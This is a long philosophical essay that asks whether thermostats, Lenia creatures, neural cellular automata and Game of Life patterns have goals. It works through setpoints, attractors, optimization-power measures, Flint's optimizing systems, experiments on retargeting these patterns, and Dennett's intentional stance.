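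In the late 1940s, the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a machine that could also change its own rule. It had four units, each with a needle that swung to either side of a central position, and the needles influenced one another through electric currents. If a needle strayed too far, a switch changed that unit's connections at random, and the switching continued until all four needles settled within their limits. The reference here is a range rather than one value, which fits the remark in Principia Cybernetica Web that a goal can be a set of acceptable states. A needle pushed slightly aside came back, as a marble does, but when the needles failed to come back, the homeostat detected the failure and switched to a different rule. A Lenia creature can't do that because its rule is fixed, and a typical NCA's rule changes only during training.

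### A room at 18 degrees

The thermostat is simple enough to work out in full. Let T be the temperature of a room and T′ the rate at which it changes:

T′ = −a(T − outside) + k(setpoint − T)

The first term is the heat that leaks through the walls, in proportion to the difference between inside and outside. The second is the heater, whose output is proportional to the error. (To keep the equation simple, the second term also cools the room if it is above the setpoint.) Take a = 0.1, k = 0.9 and a setpoint of 20. The room comes to rest where the two terms cancel:

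resting temperature = (a · outside + k · setpoint) / (a + k) = 0.1 · outside + 18

The heated room is at 18 degrees when it is 0 outside, and at 17 when it is −10. Without the heater, it would fall to the outside temperature.

The room never reaches 20, because this heater only supplies heat while there is an error. At 18, the room loses 0.1 × 18 = 1.8 degrees per unit of time through the walls, and the heater, with an error of 2, supplies 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. So the attractor is at 18 and the setpoint is at 20. If we inferred the thermostat's goal from where the room settles, our answer would be two degrees too low, or three on the colder day.

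When it is 0 outside, the equation simplifies to

T′ = −(T − 18)

An unheated room with much thinner walls, in surroundings at 18 degrees, follows the same equation as the heated room. If both rooms cool to 10 degrees through an open window and the window is then closed, both reach 15.1 degrees after one unit of time, 16.9 after two and 17.6 after three. Their temperatures match even though only the heated room is correcting an error.

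A change in the weather would distinguish these two rooms. If the surroundings get ten degrees colder, the heated room loses one degree and the unheated room loses all ten. But a different passive room can behave like the heated one even then. This room has the original walls and shares a thin metal partition with a huge tank of water at 20 degrees. If heat crosses the partition nine times as readily as it crosses the walls, the partition adds 0.9(20 − T) to the equation, exactly the heater's term. The two rooms then follow the same path from every starting temperature and in any weather, so even a long record of indoor and outdoor temperatures could not show which one has the thermostat.

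This raises a difficulty for Rosenblueth and Wiener's reply to Taylor. If purpose must be observable in behavior, and the behavior here is how the temperature changes over time, then either both rooms have a purpose or neither does.

### Finding the thermostat

To find the thermostat one has to interfere with its parts. Powers (1989), in *Living Control Systems*, describes a control loop as having a sensor, a reference signal (the setpoint) and a comparator, which finds the difference between the two. The heater also needs a source of power. In the heated room, an experimenter can change these one at a time, with 0 degrees outside:

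- Hold a candle under the thermometer so that it reads two degrees too high. The heater responds to the false reading, and the room cools to 16.2. The room beside the tank has no thermometer to deceive, and a candle can only warm it.
- Turn the dial to 22. The room rises to 19.8, although the hand on the dial supplied almost none of the heat. To do the same beside the tank, one would have to warm all the water.
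- Cut off the fuel. The room cools to 0, but the dial still stands at 20 and the thermometer still registers the error. If the tank goes cold, nothing at 20 degrees is left, because the water was both the reference and the source of heat.

These tests turn a dial, which changes where the system settles but leaves its correcting mechanism working. This makes them more discriminating than disconnecting the governor of Nagel's steam engine. Disconnecting the governor shows only that the engine's structure matters, and Bedau could show the same for a marble in a bowl by shattering the bowl.

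The dial alone isn't enough, however. A marble in a slightly tilted bowl settles in a new place just as reliably. But the bowl has no sensor. Its curved wall both determines where the lowest point is and pushes the marble towards it, without a separate reading of the marble's position that anyone could falsify.

The 1943 paper technically allows such tests, because it defines an input as any outside event that modifies the object, and this includes a candle under the thermometer. But hardly anyone would try the candle without some idea of the device's internal structure, which Rosenblueth and Wiener wanted to leave out of the analysis.

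### Local correction in Lenia

Taylor paraphrases negative feedback as the effects of an object's behaviour acting back on the object to oppose whatever it is doing. Lenia fits this paraphrase because, under Orbium's rule, growth raises the averages used to update nearby cells, and growth turns into decay when an average passes 0.169. But the paraphrase leaves out the goal, which is hard to find in Lenia.

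The value 0.169 is a better candidate for a setpoint than μ = 0.15, the average at which cells grow fastest, because a thermostat doesn't heat hardest when the room is already at the right temperature. If every cell on the grid has the same value and time is continuous, the value falls when it is above 0.169 and rises when it is a little below. With Chan's time step of 0.1, the correction is too coarse to hold the value there. A grid with 0.16 in every cell overshoots to 0.22, then falls to 0.12, 0.08 and 0. The same local correction operates in a uniform grid that is about to go blank and in a gliding Orbium, so it can't by itself make the Orbium's shape a goal. The rule has no term for the whole shape, and so no error in that shape to reduce.

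The masks of Cool and colleagues come close to the candle test. They change the average that a cell reads without changing any cell's value, and the cell grows or decays according to the false reading. This is only weak evidence that each cell has a sensor, because the same trick works on anything in a simulation. A program that simulates a marble has to look up the slope at the marble's position, and if a programmer feeds it the wrong position, the marble will roll the wrong way. The thermometer in a real room is a separate object that a builder could have left out, but in a program any dependence of one number on another can be described as a reading, so the candle test is much less informative.

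An Orbium's steering is more plausibly feedback than its self-repair is. Nahas describes a 1915 thought experiment by the psychologist Edwin Holt about a swimming creature with a light-sensitive spot on each side, each driving the fin on the opposite side. A lamp to one side makes the creature turn towards it until light reaches both spots, so the creature swims to the lamp. An Orbium with a masked region to its front right turns left until the region no longer affects its cells. In both cases the turn removes whatever caused it, but the same is true of a billiard ball that strikes a cushion at an angle and turns away until the cushion no longer touches it. Holt's creature differs from the ball because its spots and fins are separate parts, so one could cover a spot without affecting the fins. In an Orbium, the same cells both sense and turn.

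A later variant of the rule looks much more like a thermostat. Kawaguchi, Suzuki, Arita and Chan introduced asymptotic Lenia in 2021. It replaces the growth function with a target function, written S here, which returns a number between 0 and 1:

A(t + Δt) = A(t) + Δt · [S(K ∗ A(t)) − A(t)]

The bracket is a target minus a present value, so each cell has its own error term. Suppose S is a bell curve with a peak of 1 and Orbium's μ and σ. A cell at 0.5 whose neighbourhood averages 0.15 has a target of 1, and with Δt = 0.1 it moves a tenth of the way to that target, reaching 0.55. If the average is 0.20, the target is 0.008 and the cell drops to 0.45. If the neighbourhood average stayed fixed, a cell in asymptotic Lenia would settle at its target, whereas a cell in standard Lenia would normally go all the way to 0 or 1.

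But each target applies to one cell for one step. If an experimenter erases half of a glider, the cells in the gap get new targets based on averages of whatever is left. These targets may not match the values the missing half would have had, so the setpoint changes with each injury and doesn't record the uninjured body.

An equation in error-correcting form is weak evidence that a system has a setpoint, because one can write any rule x′ = F(x) as x′ = [x + F(x)] − x and call the bracket the target. For example, the ball in syrup, with x′ = x − x³, would have a target of 2x − x³, and its velocity would equal that target minus its position.

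### The target picture after training

Training a neural cellular automaton is error correction in the full cybernetic sense. The target image is the setpoint, comparing pixels gives the error, and gradient descent adjusts the network to reduce it. The parts are also separable, since a programmer who replaces the lizard image with a gecko image gets a gecko from the same procedure. However, this loop adjusts the network's weights and stops when training ends. The lizard will still regrow if the programmer then deletes the image.

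A potter shapes a bowl by checking it against a template and correcting errors until its lowest point is exactly where a customer wants it. A marble placed in the finished bowl rolls to that point, but only as any marble would. At run time the lizard has only its weights and cell states, much as the marble has only the bowl, so if there is still a setpoint, it must be in the weights or the cell states.

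A part of a system can act as a setpoint without containing a description of the value it sets. In a toilet cistern, a float rises with the water and closes the valve, and the water level depends on the length and bend of the float's arm. No part of the cistern contains a description of that level, but if a plumber bends the arm, the same valve and water pressure will hold a different one. This role makes the arm a setpoint, whatever it is made of. So failing to find a picture of a lizard in an NCA's weights does not show that the NCA lacks a setpoint.

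The objection is that nobody has found anything in the weights that does what the arm does. Hartl, Levin and Pio-Lopez (2025), in *Neural cellular automata: applications to biology and beyond classical AI*, describe these systems as goal-directed without central control, but concede that the learned rules are still largely opaque. The same 8,000 or so weights determine what the lizard looks like, how it grows and how it heals. If they can't be changed in a way that alters the picture and leaves the healing intact, then saying the setpoint is "spread through the weights" means only that the weights determine where the system ends up, as the shape of a bowl determines where a marble comes to rest. The idea of a setpoint in the weights might still hold for some networks, depending on their retargetability, which is how little one has to change to get a new end state.

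The cell states are a more promising place to look for a setpoint, because they can differ between two copies of the same network. In Stovold's network for geckos with missing legs, four values in the seed controlled which figure grew. They apparently didn't control how it healed, since many four-legged geckos that lost a leg healed into a different figure.

The gecko that was blue before its injury and green afterwards is harder to interpret. It may never have had a setpoint for its colour, or the damage may have reset the one it had. A hammer blow can knock a thermostat's dial from 20 to 15, and the thermostat will then hold the room at the wrong temperature. To decide between these explanations, an experimenter would have to find hidden values that determine the colour to which a gecko heals, then change them without changing its visible colour. If the gecko still looked blue but healed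 green after an injury that normally leaves blue geckos blue, the setpoint would be something other than the gecko's current visible image.

### Levin's target anatomy

Biologists have done a similar experiment on living animals. Michael Levin, the biologist who helped create the NCA lizard, has long argued that bodies have anatomical setpoints. On this view, the cells of an embryo or a healing animal together reduce the difference between its current anatomy and a target anatomy, as a thermostat brings a room closer to a set temperature. Embryos can reach a normal form despite injury or an unusual number of cells, and many animals rebuild what they lose. Those observations alone establish only equifinality, which attractors also explain.

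If someone cuts a planarian flatworm into pieces, a middle piece normally grows a head at one end and a tail at the other. Levin's laboratory soaked such pieces for a few days in octanol, a chemical that blocks gap junctions, the channels through which neighbouring cells exchange electrical and chemical signals. Some pieces grew a head at each end. When the researchers cut these worms again much later, in plain water, the pieces again grew two heads, although nobody had altered the worms' genes.

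In 2017 Durant, Levin and colleagues reported on the treated worms that looked normal, with one head and one tail. When the researchers cut these worms again, about a quarter of the pieces grew two heads. Worms with the same visible anatomy can therefore regenerate differently. Levin interprets this as a change to a target stored in the tissue's electrical state, which the body uses only when it has something to repair. If he is right, the experimenters changed the setpoint and left the rest of the machinery working.

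That is stronger evidence for a setpoint than anything from Lenia or NCAs, but it isn't conclusive. A worm with a hidden difference could simply be in another basin of attraction, just as a gecko can look right while its hidden channels are in an unusual state. Evidence of a mechanism that compares the stored pattern with the present body would favour a setpoint, but a persistent electrical difference doesn't show that such a comparison takes place. If the treatment had changed the setpoint to "two heads", every piece should grow two heads, as happens with worms that already have two. One piece in four looks more like the result of a system left near the boundary between two outcomes. A defender of the setpoint explanation could say that the treatment blurred the target instead of replacing it, but the explanation would fit most results if the target can be sharp, blurred or replaced.

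Levin has also used NCAs to argue that a body ages when it no longer has such a target. *Aging as a Loss of Goal-Directedness* (2024; published in *Advanced Science* in 2025), a simulation study he wrote with Léo Pio-Lopez and Benedikt Hartl, starts from the claim that adult tissues can replace failing parts only if they have a clear setpoint for the anatomy. The researchers evolved NCAs to grow a smiley face on a 16-by-16 grid within a fixed number of steps, then let them run for much longer.

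The face formed and later deteriorated. To see what sped this up, the researchers added noise to the cells' updates, made the cells less reliable at carrying them out, cut connections between neighbours, and randomly changed the network's parameters. Each change accelerated the decline, but it also happened without them. The researchers concluded that the root cause was that evolution selected for development and never supplied a goal of regeneration for afterwards. They also reported that information about lost features remained in the grid, and that giving cells the right information could restore the features, most efficiently when both the affected cells and their neighbours received it.

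One would expect this decline from any network selected only up to a deadline, like those Mordvintsev and colleagues trained in the growing regime. One can explain it by saying that the finished picture was not an attractor, and it isn't clear what the word "goal" adds. The word "loss" is also doubtful, because in the runs without parameter damage, the network is the same when the face falls apart as when it formed. Either the weights still hold the setpoint, or they never held one and the cells built the face without it.

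The restoration experiments don't supply the missing setpoint either. The experimenters knew what the face should look like and chose the information that would restore it, so they compared the damaged face with the intact one outside the grid. Traces of a lost eye may be a memory in the sense that an observer could use them to work out where the eye had been. But they would be a setpoint only if the cells used them to correct the face, which the unaided cells did not do.

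## Optimization: improbable outcomes, wide basins and changeable targets

One has to interfere with a thermostat's parts to find its setpoint. Several writers on artificial intelligence have tried to recognize optimization, the steering of events towards a particular kind of result, without first identifying a part that holds the target. Some measure how improbable the result is. Others look at how much disturbance a system can absorb on the way to it, or how easily someone can give the system a different target.

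### Ten bits from cells, ten from marbles

Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) turns improbability into a number. The calculation needs a set of possible outcomes and a preference ordering, which ranks them from best to worst. The optimization power of an outcome x is then

OP(x) = log₂ (number of possible outcomes / number of outcomes at least as good as x)

Optimization can be measured in bits, where each extra bit halves the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), the second best of eight outcomes scores log₂(8/2) = 2 bits. A one-in-a-million outcome scores about 20 bits.

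Suppose a pattern includes ten cells, each on or off, and damage sets all ten at random. Only one of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible arrangements is correct. If the pattern restores that arrangement, it scores log₂(1,024) = 10 bits.

Another example uses ten lopsided bowls, each with its lowest point to the left of a line down the middle. Someone drops a marble into each bowl at random, so every marble is equally likely to start in the left half or the right. There are again 1,024 arrangements of lefts and rights, and the marbles always end up in the one where all ten are on the left, so this is also 10 bits.

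A larger pattern would score more, but so would more marbles. A single marble can score 10 bits if we divide its bowl into 1,024 equal strips instead of two halves, and 20 bits with about a million strips. The ball in syrup can score even more. Once it is close to x = 1, its distance from that point shrinks by a factor of about 7.4 per unit of time, so if positions nearer to 1 count as better, it gains about 2.9 bits per unit of time for as long as the difference can be measured.

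The marbles can't be excluded just because they roll downhill. Yudkowsky points out that a program that plays perfect checkers also follows its instructions as deterministically as water running downhill. The formula measures how small a target the system hits, not how hard the system was to build or how complicated its route was. Yudkowsky also doesn't treat a high score as enough for a goal. A coin that always lands heads would score 30 bits in 30 tosses if heads ranked above tails, but we can describe what it does without saying that it wants to land heads.

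### Someone has to supply the ranking

The marbles scored 10 bits because "left" ranked above "right". Under the opposite ranking, which is equally consistent with the bowls, the same result is the worst of the 1,024 possible outcomes and scores zero.

For a Lenia creature, ranking the blank grid first is just as compatible with the rule as ranking recovery first, and it gives higher scores, even though recovery seems the natural choice. Suppose an Orbium can be in any of 100 by 100 positions and we distinguish 360 headings. An intact Orbium then corresponds to at least 3.6 million grids, while only one grid is blank. If we judge each outcome by the ranking that favours it, an Orbium that dies scores about 22 bits more than one that recovers, because its target is 3.6 million times smaller.

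Yudkowsky suggests inferring the ranking from the system's behaviour by using some of the evidence to guess the preferences and testing the guess on the rest. Anything with an attractor passes this test too easily. For example, if we watch where a marble stops and rank that place first, we will correctly predict that it will stop there again.

The training score for neural cellular automata ranks all possible grids by how closely they match the target image, but the programmers chose that ranking, and it covers only the visible picture. A ranking also doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. If the possible outcomes are a perfect lizard, a lizard with a toe missing and a blank grid, the second scores log₂(3/2), or 0.58 bits. The score is the same if the middle outcome is instead a single surviving toe. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* examines several ways to include the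 size of these differences and finds none satisfactory.

The formula also treats all outcomes as equally likely. A more general version replaces the count with a probability:

OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x)

P is a baseline for what would happen by default. If the default is for the ten damaged cells to stay as the damage left them, restoring them scores 10 bits. If the default is instead what the pattern's own rule does after such damage, and the pattern recovers 95 per cent of the time, the same restoration scores −log₂(0.95), or about 0.07 bits.

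In the discussion below *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one commenter noted that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and called finding the right baseline "the entire problem". Another objected that nothing surprises someone who understands a process completely, so for that person nothing would count as an optimizer. The reply was that the baseline P should describe what one would expect if no optimizer were present, whatever one actually believes. That helps when it is clear what to remove. But choosing a baseline for a self-repairing pattern requires first deciding whether the update rule counts as an optimizer, which is the question in dispute.

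### Flint's optimizing systems

In 2020 Alex Flint, an AI safety researcher, proposed looking at how reliably a system reaches its result instead of how improbable the result is. He defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger basin of attraction, and continues to do so despite perturbations. For example, a program can calculate the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess mid-run, the next steps correct it and the program still reaches the same answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference.

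Flint applies the definition to whole systems, such as a team of builders together with their materials and the building site. He doesn't require one part of the system to optimize another.

| System | Optimizing system? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | Yes, weakly | It rolls to the bottom from anywhere in the valley |
| The same ball with a robot that has the task of getting it there | Yes, more strongly | The robot can also lift the ball over a barrier |
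| Satellite in orbit | No | After a push, it stays in its new orbit |
| Tree | Yes | It grows back towards full size after losing branches or even its trunk |
| Capped bottle of water | No | The water stays in, but a molecule placed outside does not return |

The bottle is a difficult case for a measure of improbability, because the water molecules in it occupy a tiny share of the places they could be. Flint can exclude it because the target is no smaller than the basin, so the water is already in its target state.

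By the same reasoning, the NCA lizard is in the same category as the tree. An Orbium is an optimizing system with respect to its shape but not its heading, which behaves like the satellite's orbit.

Flint compares optimizing systems in several respects. Robustness is how many features of a system one can disturb, and by how much, without changing where it ends up. The ball tolerates changes in its position and speed but would no longer roll if someone made it into a cube. Duality is how clearly the system divides into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. The robot and the ball are separate in this way, while in a tree or an NCA lizard the same cells carry out the repair and undergo it.

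The third respect, retargetability, is how easily a small change makes a system converge just as reliably on a different end state. Reversing one sign in the robot's program could make it take the ball to the highest point instead of the lowest. (Many other changes of that size would disable the robot, so adding a robot makes the system more fragile in some ways.) No microscopic change would make a ball alone in a valley converge on a different end state. A tree is in between, because growing leaves of a different shape would require changing the DNA in all its cells.

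The lizard is more robust than the ball in the sense that it can recover from damage in tens of thousands of dimensions. But counting dimensions has the same weakness as counting bits, since a tray of bowls has more dimensions than one bowl. Robustness also can't be ranked on a single scale, since the Lenia creatures that Hamon and colleagues trained on obstacles coped badly with heavy noise.

Flint distinguishes optimizing systems from goal-directed agents. He counts the tree as only an optimizing system and sets aside whether it intends anything. His definition includes the ball, which Heylighen's condition about equilibrium excludes, and he treats the difference between the ball and the robot as one of degree.

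### Kosoy's objections

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI agents, objected that the definition is not new. Without the clause about perturbations, it describes an attractor, and the clause adds nothing, because a perturbation that leaves the system in its basin only gives it another starting point from which it converges by definition. Flint had acknowledged the similarity but was unsure whether dynamical systems theory covers systems that converge in some dimensions and not in others. Kosoy replied that it does, because an attractor can be a surface in state space. The attractors Cool and colleagues describe, which leave position and heading free, are of this kind.

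Researchers already measure robustness too. *Computing Resilience Measures in Dynamical Systems* (2025) defines a resilience measure as a function that takes a system's equations and one of its attractors and returns a number. Each attractor may represent a way a physical system can function, and the number rates how resilient that way of functioning is. The system doesn't need to have a goal for the measure to apply.

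Kosoy's other main objection is that agency requires learning as well as optimization. An agent can steer any world in a whole class towards an outcome without knowing beforehand which one it is in. Flint's definition leaves out learning, so Kosoy argues that a theory of dangerous optimization based on it would have to cover pandemics and runaway global warming along with AI, although they need very different remedies.

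A Lenia creature that could learn would find out whether masked regions in its world were deadly or the only safe places, then avoid or approach them accordingly. An Orbium would turn away from them in either world. Cool and colleagues used ten environments, and Hamon and colleagues used many layouts of obstacles, but the same fixed response could succeed in all of them.

Recovery may even interfere with learning. Lenia's rule has no memory apart from the grid, so a creature can retain a trace of an encounter only in its own state. Once an Orbium has fully recovered its shape, only its position and heading can still carry that trace. An NCA has more room for memory because its hidden channels can differ while the visible image stays the same. A pattern could store what it had learned in those channels, but a lasting difference there does not by itself amount to learning.

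A system may not need to learn in order to have a goal. Bedau counts the system that regulates water in the blood as goal-directed, though it needn't learn anything. If he is right, Kosoy's requirement separates agents from simpler systems that also have goals, and a Lenia creature could fail to meet it and still have a goal.

### Blocks, gliders and eaters

In 2021 Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar, also AI safety researchers, gave robustness and retargetability exact definitions in the Game of Life. They consider a finite pattern p and a context c, which is the rest of the grid. Placing p in c gives a complete grid, c(p), from which the rule then runs. A property P is a set of grids, such as all those that contain one particular pattern and nothing else. Then

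p is robust for P within a set of contexts C if, for every c in C, the grid c(p) eventually reaches P.

Disturbances are part of the context. For example, a context can include a moving pattern that will hit the pattern being studied after 50 steps. A pattern seems more like an optimizer if it succeeds in a larger set of contexts or reaches a smaller target. Krakovna and Kumar leave open how to measure the size of the set or the target. They consider counting grids, counting live cells and using the length of the shortest description.

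A pattern p is retargetable for a set of targets if, for each target, a small change to p produces a pattern that is robust for that target within the same set of contexts C. One example is a gun that fires gliders, small patterns that travel diagonally. Rotating the gun sends the gliders into a different quarter of the grid.

Krakovna and Kumar compare three common patterns with Flint's cases. The block, a square of four live cells, is like the bottle cap because it never changes. The glider is like the satellite because it doesn't return to its old path if a collision redirects it. The eater is like the ball in the valley because it can absorb a glider that arrives along the right path and then regain its shape. Several different starting grids end with only the eater.

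The block does slightly more than a bottle cap, because it can repair the loss of a cell. If an experimenter erases any one of its four cells, the other three each have two live neighbours and survive. The empty corner has three live neighbours, so it comes alive on the next step and restores the block. If the experimenter instead adds a live cell against one of the block's sides, the whole pattern vanishes within four steps. The block is therefore a self-repairing pattern with a very small basin of attraction, and hardly anyone would say that it has the goal of repairing itself.

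The definition also covers much less interesting cases. Krakovna and Kumar first thought that the empty grid would qualify as an optimizing system, because stray cells placed on it die out. They then realized that every finite pattern is robust in this sense, since a stray cell far from the pattern dies without affecting it. The same is true in Lenia, where a faint smudge in an empty part of the grid fades whatever else the grid contains. To exclude such cases, one has to decide which contexts are a fair test.

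The choice of contexts and property also limits comparisons between the Lenia experiments, since survival as defined by Hamon and colleagues is a much larger target than recovery as defined by Cool and colleagues. The definition of robustness also requires success in every context, so a creature that survives in 95 of 100 layouts is robust only within those 95.

### Can a system be both robust and retargetable?

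Krakovna and Kumar suspect that robustness and retargetability conflict. People have built working computers out of Life patterns, and changing a few cells of such a computer's input gives it a new target. But a stray glider that hits the input can change the target too.

A marble in a bowl shows the same conflict. Suppose the marble's velocity towards the bottom is k times its distance from it, and a steady wind adds a velocity h. The marble then comes to rest at a distance h/k from the bottom. In a shallow bowl, k is small, so the resting point is easy to move on purpose, but a draught can move it just as easily. A steeper bowl has a larger k, which makes the resting point harder to move, whether on purpose or by accident.

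A thermostat partly avoids the conflict because the dial and the weather act through different parts. In the heated room described earlier, turning the dial up by one degree raises the room's temperature by 0.9 degrees, while a one-degree change in the weather moves it by only 0.1, so the room is robust to the weather but can still be retargeted with the dial. A child playing with the dial can still disturb the temperature, but this is a much narrower weakness than the shallow bowl's.

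A comparable finding for a self-repairing pattern would be that a change can give it a new shape and leave its ability to repair itself intact. Experimenters have tried to retarget NCAs by changing the network's weights and by changing the cells' states.

### New pictures from small changes to the weights

*On Growth and Form, and Function* begins with a network of 12,416 parameters that grows a fish 37 pixels wide and 37 high. The researchers froze this network and trained two corrections to it, one for width and one for height. Each correction has 320 parameters, 2.6 per cent as many as the network. Adding more or less of each correction made the fish wider, narrower, taller or shorter, even at sizes not used in training. The same corrections also resized a lizard and a fire extinguisher, which were grown by other networks built on the same base.

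Producing a completely different picture requires a larger correction. The researchers trained about 25,000 such corrections for different emojis, each with 5,120 numbers, about 41 per cent as many as the network has. They then took the average correction for pictures made of two matching parts and subtracted the average for all the others. Adding enough of this difference to another network made its picture split in two.

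The 320 numbers are a small change if measured by the length of their description, but they alter thousands of weights at once, and every cell uses those weights. Random changes of the same extent would usually ruin the pattern. Finding the right numbers took 10,000 rounds of training in which the researchers supplied the target sizes.

These networks had learned to grow and maintain a picture, but not to repair it. The researchers first tried to add repair by training a correction for damage on top of a network that already grew a picture, but this made little difference. Then they returned to the shared base network and trained a correction that included damage from the start, and the resulting pattern regenerated better. But when they took the difference between this correction and the earlier one for the same picture, and added it to a network for another picture, the result was largely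 dysfunctional.

So repair was not a separate ability that could be combined with any picture. The experiments revealed nothing in the weights that sets the target the way the float's arm sets the water level in a toilet cistern. A more direct test would be to enlarge a fish that already regenerates, cut a piece out of it and see whether the piece grows back at the new size.

### Reprogramming the lizard

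In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Cellular Automata* (2021), Randazzo and colleagues tried to change the trained lizard without altering the weights of its original network. They gave about 10 per cent of its cells a different network, trained to make the whole lizard lose its tail or turn red. The tail disappeared in some runs and only shrank in others, and sometimes the whole pattern became unstable. Turning the lizard red failed completely when 10 per cent of the cells had the new network. It worked for a while when a majority, 60 per cent, had it.

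The same method worked easily on an NCA whose cells jointly identify the handwritten digit they form. The intruders learned to make the other cells classify any digit as an eight, often when only 1 per cent of the cells were intruders. Randazzo and colleagues suggest that this is because the digit's cells must always be able to change their answer, in case someone redraws part of the digit, while the lizard's cells never had to form anything but a lizard. This fits the suspected conflict between robustness and retargetability, as does the gecko that learned to change colour at a signal and also changed colour after damage. But these networks also differ in other ways, so a better test would compare networks that differ only in how many targets they have learned.

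A second method changed the state of every living cell. At each step, the researchers multiplied each cell's 16 numbers by the same 16-by-16 matrix, which they had trained to produce a particular variant. This produced lizards without tails, lizards with missing legs, and red or blue lizards. Removing the head worked least well and also removed the white markings on the back.

They could also vary the strength of the effect. If A is the matrix for the tailless lizard and I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, they used

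A_k = kA + (1 − k)I

The lizard was normal at k = 0, had no tail at k = 1, and had part of a tail in between. When k was slightly negative, the tail grew longer than normal. When k was further below zero, the pattern became unstable and eventually grew without limit.

When the researchers stopped applying the matrix at step 500, the lizard's missing parts grew back. The matrix changed the dynamics only while it was applied, and the old attractor returned with the old dynamics. Explaining the regrowth does not require a real goal that the lizard returns to once the interference ends, because a marble in a bowl can behave the same way. If a fan holds the marble part of the way up the side, the marble has a new resting point and returns to it after a push. When the fan is turned off, the marble rolls back to the bottom.

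### Patterns that follow commands

In *Goal-Guided Neural Cellular Automata*, Sudhakaran, Najarro and Risi (2022) trained a neural cellular automaton to change its target on command. A small second network, the goal encoder, converts a command into a list of numbers, which every living cell adds to its hidden channels at each step. They trained the encoder and the automaton together, choosing commands at random and comparing each result with the picture for that command.

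In the first experiment, the commands stood for ten emojis, and any finished emoji could change into any other. In the second, the picture was always a salamander, and the commands were up, down, left, right and stay. The salamander followed a person's commands for thousands of steps, along routes it had not been trained on and on a grid with nine times the area. Changing its direction meant replacing only 32 numbers. Choosing one of the five commands takes about 2.3 bits of information.

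During training, every salamander cell updated at every step. When each cell later had a 75 per cent chance of updating, the salamander still moved and roughly kept its shape. At 25 to 50 per cent, it lost some of its shape but still moved slightly in the right direction. Sudhakaran and colleagues describe this as robustness to cells not receiving the goal, but the cells missed whole updates, so the test does not isolate the effect of missing the goal.

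Being retargetable is not enough to give a system a goal. In the emoji experiment, the command is the closest equivalent to the thermostat's dial. With the command for a smiley, the grid converges on a smiley from any of the other nine pictures, and a different command makes it converge just as well on something else. But a marble on a motorized tray is also retargetable. If the tray has a raised edge and can tilt in ten directions, an operator can choose any of ten resting places, and the marble will roll there from anywhere on the tray.

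Cvjetko, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *The Artificial Experimentalist*, steered Lenia creatures without changing Lenia's rule. They trained a separate neural network to steer the creatures by adding or removing matter in small discs. The network receives a target direction and the last four grids, and each intervention lowers its score.

The researchers measured success by the cosine of the angle between the creature's direction and the target, averaged over 200 steps, so a perfect score would be 1. The controller scored 0.91 with the creatures and directions used in training, equivalent to a constant error of about 24 degrees. It did as well with new creatures, but scored 0.81 with new directions and 0.76 when both were new. A person could also guide a creature through a maze by giving the controller a series of directions.

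According to Cvjetko and colleagues, the controller learned to redirect a creature with a brief nudge, and the creature then kept its new heading without further help. The new heading lasts only because heading is a free variable. If something else turned the creature, it would not turn back, so the new heading has not become a target.

### The pattern's goal or the operator's

The steered creature is much like Flint's ball with a robot. The controller uses the target direction and the creature's recent movement to decide where to intervene. Without the controller, the creature could still repair its shape, but nothing would correct its course. The controller generally could not restore a creature whose shape had broken down. If anything here has the course as its goal, it is the controller or the person who gives the directions, not the creature.

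The division is less obvious in the salamander, because the commands act inside its cells and the cells learned to respond to them. But the update rule is the same everywhere on the grid, and a command specifies only a direction of travel, so any destination comes from the operator. If someone moved the salamander ten pixels to one side, it would continue in the commanded direction from there, and the operator would have to notice the error and steer it back.

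A system that accepts targets from outside can still have goals. Flint's builders will build a different house if given a different blueprint, but their own goals, such as getting paid, stay the same. Of the steered patterns, the salamander keeps its shape whichever direction it travels, and the Lenia creature usually keeps its shape through the maze. If either has a goal of its own, keeping that shape is the best candidate. But this kind of stability doesn't establish a goal, since a marble also keeps returning to the bottom of its bowl while someone carries the bowl through a maze.

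## The intentional stance: when does talk of goals predict more?

Cool and colleagues suggest that a Lenia creature, too, has the goal of keeping its shape. They describe their creatures as using their freedom to turn in order to preserve their form. One defense of such language is that a description in terms of goals is correct if it helps people predict what the system will do. This defense doesn't require finding a setpoint or a ranking of outcomes in the simulation.

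### Three ways to predict a system

The philosopher Daniel Dennett introduced the intentional stance in *Intentional Systems* (1971). *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguishes three strategies of prediction, or stances. Someone who takes the physical stance works out what a system will do from its material and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that the system will work as designed. Most people can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but they would need the physical stance to predict what it would do if filled with liquid helium. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs and desires. For example, they can predict that a chess computer won't take a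 knight if it would lose a rook by doing so.

All three stances can be applied to an Orbium. One can run the update rule on the whole grid (the physical stance), use a regularity such as "contact on the right makes it turn left" (the design stance), or say that it turns to preserve its shape (the intentional stance). The design stance doesn't require a designer, since Dennett also applies it to kidneys and hearts.

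The intentional stance can be applied to almost anything, so it needs a restriction. Dennett imagines ascribing to a lectern the belief that it stands at the centre of the civilized world and the desire to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but we already knew that and chose the belief and desire to fit. To exclude such cases, we can treat a goal as real to the extent that ascribing it gives reliable predictions that simpler descriptions don't.

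The criterion excludes the ball in syrup without referring to energy. "It wants to get back to 1" correctly predicts that the ball returns from 0.2, but not how long the return takes, and it wrongly predicts that a ball pushed to −0.2 will also return to 1. The equation x' = x − x³ is just as short and predicts all three correctly.

Dennett grants a thermostat beliefs and desires, but only of the most minimal kind. It can "believe" that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. But if an engineer connects the same mechanism to a valve, it will regulate the water in a tank, so nothing in its internal state is specifically about heat. Dennett then imagines giving it eyes to see people shivering, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy its own fuel. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs the device could do without internal changes, and makes it more reasonable to say it has beliefs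 about the temperature of that particular room.

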